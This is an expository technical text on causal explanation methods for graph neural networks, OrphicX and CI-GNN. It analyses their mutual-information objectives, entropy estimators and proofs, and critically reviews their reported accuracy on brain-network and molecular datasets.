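Gem scores a graph's edges by deleting them, which works less well when the edges depend on one another. *OrphicX* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2022) therefore looks for causes in a learned representation instead of in the edges. Like Gem, it explains a graph neural network that is already trained. Its encoder gives each node 16 numbers, three for the causal part α and 13 for the non-causal part β. The decoder rebuilds the graph's edges from both parts. It also uses α alone to give each edge a weight, and the edges with the highest weights form the explanation.

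OrphicX needs the network's outputs and gradients but not the true labels, so it avoids the mismatch between Gem's aim and its formula.

Graphs bring a complication that the images did not have. The decoder produces only edges, while the network also reads the attributes of each node, such as which element an atom is. Lin and colleagues treat these attributes, X, as a confounder between α and Ŷ. They correct for it with a standard formula from Pearl's theory, the backdoor adjustment:

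P(Ŷ | do(α)) = Σ P(Ŷ | α, X) P(X),

where the sum runs over the possible attributes.

Suppose half of all molecules contain nitrogen, and 80% of those have a ring, compared with 20% of the others. A network predicts a 0.9 probability of causing mutations for molecules with nitrogen and 0.1 for the rest, whether or not they have a ring. The average prediction is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 for molecules with a ring and 0.26 for those without, so a measure based on observation would attribute an effect to the ring. The adjustment gives both groups the same mix, half with nitrogen and half without. Both averages become 0.5, so the adjusted measure correctly attributes no effect to the ring.

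To calculate the adjusted probabilities, the program combines structures with attributes from other molecules, and some of these combinations may be chemically impossible. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues included D to avoid such inputs. The method also needs a lot of computing power, because each estimate of the information flow averages over 25,000 combinations of samples.

Training maximises the information flow from α to Ŷ while minimising the autoencoder's loss, the share of edges in the explanation, and the difference between the network's outputs on the explanation and on the full graph. When Lin and colleagues removed the information flow term from the objective, the influence on the prediction spread across all 16 numbers, so this term appears to produce the split.

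They also added random noise to each block and decoded the results. On the Mutag molecules, the strongest noise reduced the network's accuracy from 93.5% to 82.6% when added to α, but only to 92.6% when added to β, even though β has over four times as many numbers. At least on average, the split therefore separates what matters to this network from what does not.

OrphicX's explanations, which are built from α, did better than Gem's in Lin and colleagues' comparison. Given 70% of the edges in each Mutag molecule, the network made the same prediction as on the full graph for 77.2% of molecules with OrphicX's explanations and 71.4% with Gem's. On the artificial graphs with houses, five-edge explanations scored 82.4% for OrphicX and 64.7% for Gem. But the Gem study had reported 93.4% for Gem on graphs of the same description, also with five-edge explanations. Differences in the trained network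 or the test nodes might explain the drop, but it is large enough to make the size of OrphicX's advantage hard to judge. OrphicX is also trained directly to preserve the network's output, which is close to what this test measures.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether adjusting for node attributes makes explanations robust. They divided the molecules into two clusters with different attributes, trained OrphicX on one and tested it on the other. They concluded that it was robust. With 90% of the edges, accuracy on Mutag fell only from 83.2% to 81.5%, which supports their conclusion, but with 70% it fell from 77.2% to 67.1%.

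### Building the split into the classifier

O'Shaughnessy's method and OrphicX both add a second model to explain the first, and its explanations can be wrong. Zheng, Yu and Chen tried to avoid this problem in *CI-GNN* (2023) with a graph neural network that learns the split as part of making its own predictions. They designed it to diagnose psychiatric disorders from brain networks, in which nodes are brain regions and edges show how strongly the activity of two regions is related.

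CI-GNN assumes that α and β together generate the graph, and that only α causes the label Y. This is a stronger assumption than O'Shaughnessy and colleagues needed. Their causal arrows ran through a decoder and a classifier that anyone could inspect. In CI-GNN, the arrow from α to Y is a claim about patients, and training does not test it. *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (Mesinovic, Buhlan and Zhu, 2025) proposes distinguishing "causally-inspired" architectures from causally validated discoveries. By that standard, CI-GNN is causally inspired, because it assumes its causal graph.

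The model has four modules. A graph autoencoder represents each node with 64 numbers, 56 in block α and 8 in block β, and learns to rebuild the graph from both.

The causal effect estimator compares α, β and the true labels across many graphs. It measures I(α;Y|β), which is the static Granger test with α as the input being tested and β as all the other information. It also measures I(α;β), the information the two blocks share.

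The subgraph generator turns α into edges. If α is a table with one row per node, the generator calculates

σ(αα^T).

As in Gem's decoder, each pair of nodes gets a sum of products, which the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts to an edge weight. If each node has a row of only two numbers, the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1) have a sum of 2·1 + 1·1 = 3 and an edge weight of 0.95, while the rows (2, 1) and (−1, −1) have a sum of −3 and a weight of 0.05. Rows with nothing in common have a sum of 0 but still get a weight of 0.5, so a researcher who wants a short list of edges has to choose a cutoff.

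The last module is an ordinary graph neural network that predicts the label from this subgraph. The subgraph is generated without β, so changing β cannot affect the prediction through the subgraph.

### The loss and the training stages

The loss for learning the representation is

reconstruction loss + 0.001 × [−I(α;Y|β) + I(α;β)].

Minimising it favours an α that carries information about the label that β lacks, and discourages overlap between the blocks. Training runs for 450 epochs (passes through the training data). The autoencoder learns α and β in the first 150, and the classifier learns to predict labels from the subgraphs in the remaining 300. The first stage doesn't need a classifier because the estimator uses the true labels.

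With two equally common classes, I(α;Y|β) cannot exceed 1 bit, so with a weight of 0.001, even a perfect α lowers the loss by at most 0.001 through this term. That may be enough to decide between representations that rebuild the graph about equally well, but a cleaner split can offset only a very small increase in reconstruction error.

More seriously, the loss can reach its minimum without any split. Suppose α describes the entire graph and β is random noise. Then α contains all the graph's information about the label, the blocks share no information, and the decoder can rebuild the graph from α alone. Neither causal term penalises irrelevant details in α. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues guard against this by enlarging α only while its influence on the output keeps rising, and OrphicX does so by limiting α to three numbers and penalising large explanations. CI-GNN gives α seven eighths of the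 numbers in the two blocks, which leaves plenty of room for irrelevant information.

Requiring the causal part α and the non-causal part β to be independent causes trouble with spurious features, which are the main thing β should capture. *SPMotif*, a dataset described in *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (2024), is built so that certain motifs occur more often with certain base graphs, although the motif alone determines the label. If house motifs usually come with ladder base graphs, the base graph carries information about the motif. An α that records the motif and a β that records the base graph would then share information, and the loss would penalise the split that a researcher wants.

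*A Recipe for Causal Graph Regression* (2025) raises a related objection to other graph models that extract a causal subgraph. These models treat the rest of the graph as pure noise, although it may help predict the outcome, and so they force all the predictive information into the causal part. The paper proposes adding a term for the information about the outcome in the non-causal part.

### One graph, from input to prediction

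Zheng and colleagues illustrate their model with BA-2Motifs, an artificial dataset that *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020) introduced. Each graph is a random base graph joined to either a house or a five-node cycle, and the label records which. The graphs have 25 nodes and an average of 25.48 edges, according to *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index*. These figures fit a base of 20 nodes and 19 edges, one connecting edge, and a motif with six edges for a house or five for a cycle.

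For a graph that contains a house, the encoder produces 25 × 56 = 1,400 numbers for α and 25 × 8 = 200 for β. Ideally, α describes the house and β describes the base. The decoder uses all 1,600 numbers to rebuild the 26 edges. The generator uses only α to assign a weight to each of the 300 possible pairs of nodes. Ideally, the six edges of the house get weights near 1 and the other 294 pairs get weights near 0. The classifier takes this weighted graph as input and outputs "house". If a researcher replaced α with the α of a cycle graph, the output should change to "cycle".

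The loss doesn't require this ideal result. A house is a five-node cycle with one extra edge, the beam under the roof, so an α that described only the beam, or only the triangle above it, would contain the full 1 bit of information about the label. An α that recorded the total number of edges would also contain it in most cases, since graphs with houses typically have one more. Because these motifs overlap, *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* also uses a dataset that pairs the house with a three-by-three grid.

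The generator may also be unable to reproduce the motif. This can happen when every node starts with the same value, as in the version of the data that *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses. In a cycle with nodes numbered 1 to 5 in order and node 1 joined to the base, nodes 3 and 4 are mirror images, so a graph neural network gives them identical numbers, apart from any random sampling. The weight between nodes 2 and 3, which share an edge, must then equal the weight between nodes 2 and 4, which do not. Researchers can remove such false edges by keeping only edges in the original graph. Brain regions are less likely to have this problem because each has its own pattern of activity.

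A subgraph can also come from the wrong part of the graph. The encoder processes much or all of the graph before the generator produces the subgraph, so it can store the label in the numbers of any node within reach of the motif. For example, it might learn to give three nodes of the base graph similar numbers whenever there is a house nearby, and opposite numbers whenever there is a cycle. The classifier would then predict the label perfectly from the edges among those three nodes, even though the explanation would contain none of the motif.

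### How the three methods differ

| | O'Shaughnessy and colleagues | OrphicX | CI-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it makes the explanation | After training the classifier | After training the classifier | As part of each prediction |
| Target | Model output Ŷ | Model output Ŷ | True label Y |
| Independence of α and β | Assumed, and encouraged by the autoencoder | Encouraged by the autoencoder only | Encouraged by a penalty on I(α;β) |
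| Numbers in α and β | 1 and 7 for the digits | 3 and 13 per node | 56 and 8 per node |

As with removal scores, whether to train α on the classifier's output or on the label depends on whether the aim is to explain the model or the world. An α trained on a poor classifier's output would reproduce the classifier's mistakes. Zheng and colleagues use the label and compare the two targets in an appendix.

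None of the methods guarantees independence. A variational autoencoder encourages it by pulling its representations towards a bell-shaped distribution in which all the numbers are independent, but this competes with rebuilding the input. If α and β remain correlated in real images, drawing them separately produces combinations that rarely or never occur. *CI-GNN* criticises OrphicX for not ensuring independence and adds an explicit penalty, but this penalty is also weak because its weight is only 0.001.

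An explanation that is part of the prediction should be more faithful than one from a separate model, but only if the classifier has no other source of information. The formula for CI-GNN's classifier includes the node features X as well as α. Brain researchers often describe each region by its correlations with every other region. If X holds these correlations, it contains the whole brain network, and the classifier could base a diagnosis on connections that the subgraph leaves out.

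## What does the conditional mutual information term add?

CI-GNN's loss rewards a high I(α;Y|β) and a low I(α;β). O'Shaughnessy's method and OrphicX maximise the information that α carries about the model's output, without conditioning on β. *CI-GNN* names I(α;Y) as a possible substitute but leaves the comparison to future work, so the case for conditioning on β is mainly theoretical.

### Two ways to rewrite the term

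By the chain rule, the information in both blocks is I(α,β;Y) = I(β;Y) + I(α;Y|β). Rearranging gives

I(α;Y|β) = I(α,β;Y) − I(β;Y).

Maximising the conditional term makes α and β jointly informative about the label while leaving as little label information as possible in β. The plain term, I(α;Y), depends only on α, so it doesn't change with how much label information β contains.

The two independent witnesses to a coin toss, each right nine times in ten, show the difference. The table gives all quantities in bits.

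| Contents of α | Contents of β | Plain term, I(α;Y) | Conditional term | Overlap, I(α;β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both reports | Nothing | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Both reports | Second report | 0.74 | 0.21 | 1 |
| First report | Second report | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.32 |

Copying the second report into β doesn't change the plain term, but it lowers the conditional term by 0.53 bits, which is the amount of information β now contains about the toss.

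In an ideal autoencoder, α and β together preserve everything in the graph, so I(α,β;Y) is fixed. The conditional term can then be raised only by removing label information from β. The plain term is highest when α contains all the label information, even if β contains it too.

A second identity comes from expanding I(α;Y,β), the information that α has about the label and β together, in both possible orders:

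I(α;β) + I(α;Y|β) = I(α;Y) + I(α;β|Y).

If α and β are independent, I(α;β) is zero and

I(α;Y|β) = I(α;Y) + I(α;β|Y).

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues prove this version in an appendix. The extra term, I(α;β|Y), measures how much information each block carries about the other once the label is known. When the blocks are independent, this term measures their synergy.

The paper's example is an auction in which a painting's beauty and its historical value are independent. If we know that a painting sold, learning that it has no historical value suggests that it is beautiful. Suppose half of all paintings are beautiful, half have historical value, and a painting sells if it has either quality. If α is beauty and β is historical value, then I(α;Y) is 0.31 bits and I(α;β|Y) is 0.19 bits, so the conditional term is their sum, 0.50 bits.

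This extra reward suits a model that predicts from both blocks, but CI-GNN's classifier takes as input a subgraph generated from α alone, so it cannot use information that appears only in combination with β. In the exclusive-or example, with one input in each block, the conditional term reaches its maximum of 1 bit even though α alone carries no information about the label. The classifier's loss would penalize such an α, but only after the first stage of training has shaped the representation.

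O'Shaughnessy and colleagues considered the conditional term but chose the unconditional one, because they did not expect learned blocks to interact the way beauty and historical value do. In their simulations with a linear decoder and a linear classifier, both terms led to the same α, so the choice matters mainly when the blocks interact.

### What the separate penalty does

Without assuming independence, the second identity is I(α;Y|β) = I(α;Y) + I(α;β|Y) − I(α;β). The conditional term therefore already includes a charge for overlap. Subtracting CI-GNN's separate penalty doubles that charge:

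I(α;Y|β) − I(α;β) = I(α;Y) + I(α;β|Y) − 2·I(α;β).

The separate penalty matters most for details unrelated to the label. In the example of handwritten 3s and 8s, suppose α records both the loop and the stroke thickness, while β records the thickness again. If thickness is independent of the digit, knowing the digit doesn't reduce the overlap, so I(α;β|Y) and I(α;β) are both 1 bit and cancel. This leaves the conditional term at 1 bit, the same as without the duplication. The separate penalty subtracts 1 bit, bringing the total to zero.

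Removing the thickness from either block would restore the full score, so the penalty discourages duplication but doesn't determine which block should keep the thickness.

### The proof in CI-GNN

*CI-GNN* states as a corollary that I(α;Y|β) measures the causal effect of α on Y in Granger's sense. The proof compares the error rates of two predictions of the label and then replaces the error rates with conditional entropies. To justify the replacement, it cites bounds on the lowest possible error rate, e, for predicting a label with L classes from an input X:

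(H(Y|X) − 1) / log₂ L ≤ e ≤ H(Y|X) / 2.

It then takes the difference

H(Y|α) − H(Y|α,β)

and equates it with I(α;Y|β). But this difference is I(β;Y|α), the benefit of adding β when α is already known. If α determines a two-class label and β is noise, the printed difference is 0 bits when it should be 1 bit. The correct calculation starts from H(Y|β). This is probably a slip, because the main text and the sample code both use the correct formula for the conditional term.

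The bounds are a more serious problem. With two classes, the lower bound is never positive, because log₂ L is 1 and H(Y|X) is at most 1. BA-2Motifs and all three brain datasets in the study have two classes. The lower bound comes from Fano's inequality, whose full form is more informative. For two classes and a conditional entropy of 0.8 bits, the full form implies an error rate of at least 24%.

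Even good bounds on two error rates do not determine the difference between them. Suppose H(Y|β) is 0.9 bits and H(Y|α,β) is 0.5 bits. The printed bounds then put the error rate between 0% and 45% without α, and between 0% and 25% with it. These ranges are consistent with α reducing the error rate by as much as 45 percentage points or increasing it by as much as 25.

Information can also rise while the error rate stays the same, for example when we add a report from a witness who is right 60% of the time to one from a witness who is right 90% of the time.

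A much simpler proof uses logarithmic loss instead of the error rate. Gadgil and colleagues proved that withholding α from the best predictor raises this loss by exactly I(α;Y|β), so the proof needs no bounds. The corollary is therefore correct about the static Granger test, as long as "causal effect" means only an improvement in prediction.

### The appeal to interventions

Zheng and colleagues also offer a reason to read the term as an effect of intervention. They cite O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' result that

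I(α→Y | do(β)) = I(α;Y|β).

The left side is the information flow from α to Y when someone also sets β from outside. The right side uses only observed data.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues proved the equality for their causal graph, in which independent blocks α and β produce an image and the classifier turns the image into an output. The proof relies on two facts. Setting β gives the same distribution of α as observing β, and setting both blocks gives the same distribution of the output as observing both. These facts hold because neither block has a cause within the graph and the blocks affect the output only through the image.

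CI-GNN replaces the classifier's output with a patient's diagnosis. Its graph also includes what Zheng and colleagues call a spurious correlation between β and Y. This correlation must have a source, and the equality does not hold for the likely sources.

One possibility is a confounder of β and Y. Suppose an illness occurs in everyone who has a certain pattern of brain connections, α, and in everyone who drinks heavily. Drinking also leaves a harmless mark, β, on the brain scan. Half of people have the pattern, half drink heavily, and the two are independent. The arithmetic is the same as for the paintings, so I(α;Y|β) is 0.50 bits. This figure is high because observing the mark reveals who drinks. Adding or erasing the mark by hand would reveal nothing about drinking, so the information flow from α is lower, at 0.31 bits.

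Alternatively, β may correlate with the illness because it correlates with α. Suppose α alone determines the illness, and β matches α nine times in ten because they share a cause. Since β already predicts the label in most cases, I(α;Y|β) is only 0.47 bits. This understates the information flow, which is the full 1 bit because setting β by hand breaks its connection with α.

The penalty on I(α;β) could fix this second case by making the blocks independent, but β would then be uncorrelated with the illness. The cited equality therefore fails in the situation Zheng and colleagues designed the model for, where β predicts the label without causing it.

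### Entropy from a table of similarities

To compute the conditional term, CI-GNN breaks it into four entropies:

I(α;Y|β) = H(α,β) + H(Y,β) − H(β) − H(α,Y,β).

The usual way to estimate these requires the probability distribution of α and β. This is impractical here because α has 1,400 numbers for each BA-2Motifs graph and a training batch has only 32 graphs. CI-GNN instead uses a method from *Measures of Entropy from Data Using Infinitely Divisible Kernels* (Sanchez Giraldo, Rao and Principe, 2012) designed to avoid estimating the distribution.

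The method starts by giving each pair of samples a similarity between 0 and 1. In CI-GNN's sample code, the similarity is exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the distance between the samples and σ is an adjustable width. The program arranges the similarities of all n samples in an n × n table and divides every entry by n. It then calculates the table's eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, which describe how much of the variation lies along each of n independent directions. They are never negative and they add up to 1, so the program can treat them like probabilities and calculate

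H = log₂(λ₁^δ + … + λₙ^δ) / (1 − δ).

This is the formula for Rényi entropy, a family of measures with an adjustable order, δ. As δ approaches 1, it becomes the ordinary entropy formula applied to the eigenvalues. CI-GNN sets δ to 1.01. Sanchez Giraldo and colleagues point out that the measure resembles von Neumann entropy from quantum physics.

If all n samples are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the entropy is 0. If no sample resembles any other, every eigenvalue is 1/n and the entropy is log₂ n, its maximum.

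To compute a joint entropy, the program multiplies the similarity tables entry by entry and rescales the result. Two samples then count as similar only if they are similar in every variable. *Multivariate Extension of Matrix-based Rényi's α-order Entropy Functional* (Yu, Sánchez Giraldo and colleagues, 2018) extended this definition from two variables to any number. CI-GNN needs the extension to compute H(α,Y,β). Shujian Yu is an author of both papers.

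A batch of two samples, one patient and one control, is small enough to work through by hand in the limit of order 1. Suppose α and Y differ completely between the two, with a similarity of 0, while β is identical. The table for α has ½ in both diagonal entries and 0 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are ½ and ½, so its entropy is 1 bit. The table for β has ½ in every entry. Its eigenvalues are 1 and 0, so its entropy is 0. Any product that includes α or Y has zeros off the diagonal and an entropy of 1 bit, so the estimate is

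I(α;Y|β) = 1 + 1 − 0 − 1 = 1 bit.

If β also differs completely, all four entropies are 1 bit and the estimate is 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0. If the two values of β instead have a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues for β are 0.9 and 0.1, so H(β) is 0.47 bits and the estimate is 0.53 bits.

An estimate of 0 makes sense if β distinguishes patients from controls, but two samples are not enough to tell whether it does or whether β differs between the two people for reasons unrelated to the illness. The same problem can occur in a full batch of 32. If no two values of β resemble each other, H(β) is already at its maximum of log₂ 32 = 5 bits. Adding the label cannot raise the entropy further, so the estimate is 0 for every possible α.

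### Caps, widths and noise

Skean, Hoyos Osorio and colleagues (2023), in *DiME*, stress that these quantities are not estimates of Shannon's entropy or mutual information, even as the order approaches 1. For example, two identical continuous variables have infinite mutual information, because each gives the other to unlimited precision, but the similarity method gives at most log₂ n bits. A label with two classes has at most 1 bit, so the 5-bit cap doesn't limit H(Y) itself, but the cap still matters because the other entropies in the formula can approach it.

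The results also depend on the width σ. Skean and colleagues show that shrinking σ makes all samples look different and pushes the estimated mutual information to its maximum, whatever the data. If σ is very large, all samples look alike and the estimate misses real dependence. *Information flows of diverse autoencoders* (2021) lists the width and the data's scale and dimension as crucial to the method's performance.

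Yu and colleagues suggest, as one option, a width σ of 10 to 20% of the range of distances between samples. By their similarity formula, two samples half the range apart would then have a similarity of at most 0.04. CI-GNN instead recalculates σ for each batch as an average distance, so a typical pair has a similarity of about e⁻¹ = 0.37. Recalculating σ prevents the encoder from raising the score by multiplying all its outputs by a constant, but it does not make the estimates accurate.

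An extreme case shows how large the errors can be. Points with many independent random coordinates are all nearly the same distance apart. Suppose α and β both consist of such coordinates, and a batch contains 16 patients and 16 controls. Every pair then has a similarity of 0.37 in each block. If patients and controls have a similarity of 0 in the label's table, the method gives the following values at order 1.

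| Quantity | Estimate (bits) | True value (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Information shared by α and β | 3.20 | 0 |
| Uncertainty about Y given β | 0.29 | 1 |
| Information from α about Y given β | 0.22 | 0 |

By this measure, the noise in β appears to explain most of the label. A perfect α could score at most 0.29 bits, and a random α scores 0.22.

This error can harm training because it varies with the representation, and training depends on how the estimate changes. If α were the same for every graph, the estimate would be 0, so spreading the values of α apart at random raises the estimate without adding any information about the label. Trained representations are more structured than noise, so the errors in practice may be smaller.

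Conditional mutual information is hard to estimate directly because it is a difference between close, noisy values, as *Extracting individual variable information for their decoupling, direct mutual information* (Duda, 2023) notes. In the last row, the calculation is 4.79 + 4.29 − 4.00 − 4.87 = 0.22 after rounding, so a 5% error in any one of the four entropies would be about as large as the answer.

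The sample code for CI-GNN also has an error in its calculation of I(α;β). As printed, it passes the tables for α and β to the entropy function as separate arguments instead of multiplying them, so it does not compute their joint entropy. The full program that Zheng and colleagues released may not contain this error.

### Other ways to estimate the term

A common alternative is Mutual Information Neural Estimation (MINE), which trains a neural network to approximate mutual information by comparing real pairs of values with pairs shuffled to remove any dependence. Zheng and colleagues rejected MINE because training it together with the rest of the model can be unstable and even produce negative values for mutual information. The similarity method needs no extra network, and its gradient can be calculated directly. These advantages concern convenience more than accuracy.

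Skean and colleagues compared four related neural estimators on pairs of 20-dimensional Gaussian variables whose true mutual information they could calculate. Three gave more erratic estimates as the true value rose. The fourth, InfoNCE, underestimated mutual information once the true value exceeded the logarithm of the batch size, so neural estimators can also have a cap.

Their own measure, DiME, keeps the similarity tables but corrects for chance by shuffling the samples of one variable, repeating the estimate and subtracting the result from the original. In the noise example, every pair has the same similarity, so shuffling changes nothing and the corrected value for I(α;β) is 0, as it should be. DiME still doesn't estimate mutual information in bits, but in the Gaussian test it increased as the true value increased. CI-GNN could use this correction for its penalty on I(α;β). The conditional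 term would need a kind of shuffling that preserves the relationship between α and β and the relationship between Y and β.

Duda proposes removing the effect of β first. For each value of β, the method replaces α with its rank, from 0 to 1, among the values α could take given that β, and does the same for Y. The mutual information between these ranks measures the dependence that β does not explain. The method avoids subtracting large entropies but requires a good model of how α and Y depend on β. Duda reports only initial tests of this method.

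For a label with a few classes, a researcher could also train one classifier on β and another on both blocks, then subtract their log losses. But both classifiers would have to keep adapting as the encoder changes, which could bring back the instability that Zheng and colleagues wanted to avoid.

### Why conditional independence is hard to test

The conditional term is zero exactly when α and Y are independent given β. Testing this from data is much harder than testing ordinary independence.

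To test whether two variables are independent, a researcher can shuffle one of them many times and check whether the relationship is stronger in the real data than in the shuffled data. This controls the rate of false positives for any distribution. If the test conditions on a third variable that takes only a few values, the researcher can run it separately for each value. But when the conditioning variable is continuous, like β, each value normally occurs only once, so there is nothing to shuffle.

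*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that this obstacle is fundamental. Suppose a test produces false positives at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which the variables are conditionally independent. It then also detects real conditional dependence at most 5% of the time, whatever form the dependence takes and however large the sample. The theorem still applies when the label is discrete, as in CI-GNN, because only the conditioning variable has to be continuous.

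*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how a conditional independence test can fail. Let C be a random number, and let A and B each equal the thirtieth decimal digit of C plus independent noise. A and B are independent given C, but anyone who doesn't know to look at that digit will find that A and B are strongly related and that C seems irrelevant. A test that avoids this mistake for every possible way of hiding a common influence has to reject independence so rarely that it is useless.

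Tests also often fail on ordinary data, for reasons that such contrived cases do not explain. He and colleagues trace many of those failures to errors in regression. A typical test predicts A from C and B from C, then checks whether the two sets of prediction errors are related. The difficulty comes from having to estimate how A and B each depend on C. If the researcher knew these relationships exactly, a simple test could control false positives and, with enough data, detect any given dependence.

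For example, suppose A and B each equal C plus independent noise, and C and both noises have a variance of 1. If both regressions estimate the slope on C as 0.9 instead of 1, each set of errors still contains a tenth of C. The errors then have a correlation of about 0.01, although A and B are independent given C. With 100,000 samples, a test would usually find this significant. More data makes such a false positive more likely, unless it also improves the regressions quickly enough. For Shah and Peters' test, this means the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors must shrink faster than 1/n.

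Every practical method therefore needs an assumption about how small a difference in the conditioning variable can matter. In CI-GNN, the width σ sets this scale. If two values of β differ by a twentieth of σ, their similarity is 0.998, so the estimator treats them as almost identical. An encoder could, in principle, store the label in differences of this size. β would then determine the label and the true value of I(α;Y|β) would be zero, but the estimate would hardly change.

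A researcher can check for this kind of leak after training. By the first identity, the conditional term penalises I(β;Y), which involves no conditioning, so the theorem does not rule out this check. The researcher can train a new classifier to predict the label from β alone, then compare its accuracy on unseen graphs before and after shuffling their labels. A clear difference would show that β still contains label information. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that β contains none, because the classifier might have missed it.

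## How well does the learned split work in experiments?

A rough estimate of conditional mutual information can still help training, so only experiments can show whether CI-GNN works. In *CI-GNN*, Zheng, Yu and Chen tested the model on seven datasets. One was BA-2Motifs, a set of artificial graphs that each contain either a house-shaped pattern or a cycle. Three contained brain networks from functional MRI scans, which track the activity of each brain region while a person rests: ABIDE for autism, REST-meta-MDD for depression, and part of the Japanese collection SRPBS for schizophrenia. The other three contained molecules and proteins, which test whether the method works outside neuroscience.

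For each dataset, they trained on 80% of the graphs, kept 10% for validation and tested on the remaining 10%. They did this three times.

### Accuracy on the brain scans

CI-GNN had the highest accuracy on all three brain datasets. The last two columns of the table show roughly how many people are in each test set and how many people CI-GNN's lead amounts to.

| Dataset | CI-GNN | Best rival | People in a test set | Lead, in people |
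|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABIDE (autism) | 0.71 | 0.69 | 100 | 2 |
| REST-meta-MDD (depression) | 0.72 | 0.68 | 160 | 6 |
| SRPBS (schizophrenia) | 0.93 | 0.89 | 18 | less than 1 |

The schizophrenia result is the most impressive and the least certain. The dataset has 184 people, and in a test set of 18, each person changes accuracy by more than five points. If a model gets 17 of 18 right, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 73% to nearly 100%. Repeating the test helps, but the three test sets contain at most 54 different people, and even then a four-point lead would come from about two of them.

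The other two datasets are larger, but the leads are still small. A model that is right 71% of the time typically scores four or five points above or below that on a random test set of 100 people, and the lead on ABIDE is two points. Comparing models on the same people removes some of this noise, because a hard case tends to be hard for every model. Even so, *CI-GNN* found a significant difference between its model and only two rivals, SIB, which learns to reduce each graph to a small predictive subgraph, and RC-Explainer, which builds up an explanation one edge at a time.

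CI-GNN's lead on the schizophrenia data depended on a choice unrelated to causality, the readout. This is the step in which a graph neural network combines the numbers from all the nodes into one description so that it can classify the whole graph. Changing the readout raised CI-GNN's accuracy from 0.84 to 0.93, while the best rival scored 0.89. A fair comparison would therefore have to give every rival the same choice of readouts.

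Four of the rival methods in the results table have identical rows on the autism and depression data. Separate measurements would rarely produce this, so the table may contain a copying error. Such an error wouldn't affect CI-GNN's own figures, but it makes the size of its lead harder to trust.

### Hospitals the model has not seen

A random split puts people from the same hospital in both the training set and the test set. Hospitals differ in their scanners and in the mix of people they scan, and a model can use these differences to predict who is ill. If one hospital contributed 80 patients and 20 healthy volunteers, a model that identified the hospital's scanner and labelled everyone scanned there a patient would be right for 80% of them without detecting any sign of the illness.

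The leave-one-site-out test prevents this. The researcher trains the model on all sites but one, tests it on the site left out, and repeats this for every site. On ABIDE, CI-GNN averaged 0.71 and SIB averaged 0.64. On the depression data, *CI-GNN* reports its model's accuracy as 0.73 in the table but 0.77 in the text.

This is statistically the strongest evidence for CI-GNN, because every person is a test case once. With over 1,000 people in ABIDE, a seven-point lead is unlikely to be luck. But SIB was the only other method in this test, and it was one of the two that CI-GNN had already clearly beaten, so the result doesn't show how CI-GNN compares with stronger methods at new hospitals.

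It is also surprising that CI-GNN was as accurate at unseen sites as on random splits, or slightly more accurate. This may be partly because leaving out one site of many usually leaves more than 80% of the people for training. Later studies, however, have found unseen sites much harder.

### Finding a planted motif

Researchers can check explanations directly on BA-2Motifs because they know which edges belong to the house or the cycle. CI-GNN scored 0.88 for agreement with the motif, compared with 0.86 for PGExplainer and 0.83 for OrphicX.

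The order of these scores gives little support to the causal design. PGExplainer, which has no causal term, scored within 0.02 of CI-GNN, and OrphicX, which maximises a causal information flow, scored below both. Agreement with a motif is also an imperfect measure, because a network may need only part of a house motif to recognise it.

More importantly, BA-2Motifs doesn't contain the problem the split is meant to solve. The same random process generates the base graphs whether the motif is a house or a cycle, so they don't predict the label. A method can score well by finding the only part of the graph that does. SPMotif would be a harder test because its base graphs also predict the label, and the model would still have to put them in β.

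### Removing parts of the model

Zheng, Yu and Chen also ran ablations, removing or replacing one part of the model to see what it contributed. The version with neither causal term is the most relevant comparison for the Granger idea, because it keeps the rest of the architecture. Any effect on accuracy has to be judged against the nine points that came from the readout alone.

Another version kept the conditional term but dropped the penalty on I(α;β). In the full model, the measured dependence between the blocks fell from 0.044 to 0.032 during training. Without the penalty, it stayed at 0.043. The penalty therefore reduced the dependence, despite its weight of only 0.001, but nearly three quarters of the dependence remained. The drop also doesn't show that label information moved out of β, since the blocks could instead have stopped sharing details unrelated to the diagnosis.

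A third version replaced the true label with the model's own output in the causal terms, as O'Shaughnessy's method and OrphicX do. Accuracy was 0.91, compared with 0.93 with the true label. The 0.93 matches the schizophrenia result, and on test sets of that size, a difference of two percentage points amounts to about one person across three runs combined, so the experiment gives no real reason to prefer either target for accuracy.

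### A rerun on depression

Kaizhong Zheng, first author of *CI-GNN*, later tested the model again with mostly different colleagues. In *Functional connectivity–based classification and subtyping of major depression for precision mental health*, Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared CI-GNN and 11 other models with a new model, EH-BrainGNN. They used ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the people into ten groups and uses each group once as the test set. They chose each model's settings using only the training groups.

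| Method | REST-meta-MDD, 1,604 people | SRPBS depression data, 446 people |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the larger class | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Support vector machine | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Standard graph network (GCN) | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| CI-GNN | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| BrainIB | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| EH-BrainGNN | 0.74 | 0.73 |

On REST-meta-MDD, CI-GNN scored 0.67, five points below the original result. It also scored lower than a support vector machine, a much older method that treats the brain network as a list of numbers rather than a graph. On the smaller Japanese dataset, CI-GNN scored highest among the existing methods, but by only two points.

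The rerun deserves more weight than the original figure because it tested every person rather than a tenth of them at a time, but it is not an independent replication. The researchers had less reason to tune CI-GNN than their own new model, which would tend to lower CI-GNN's score. But they had just as little reason to tune the support vector machine.

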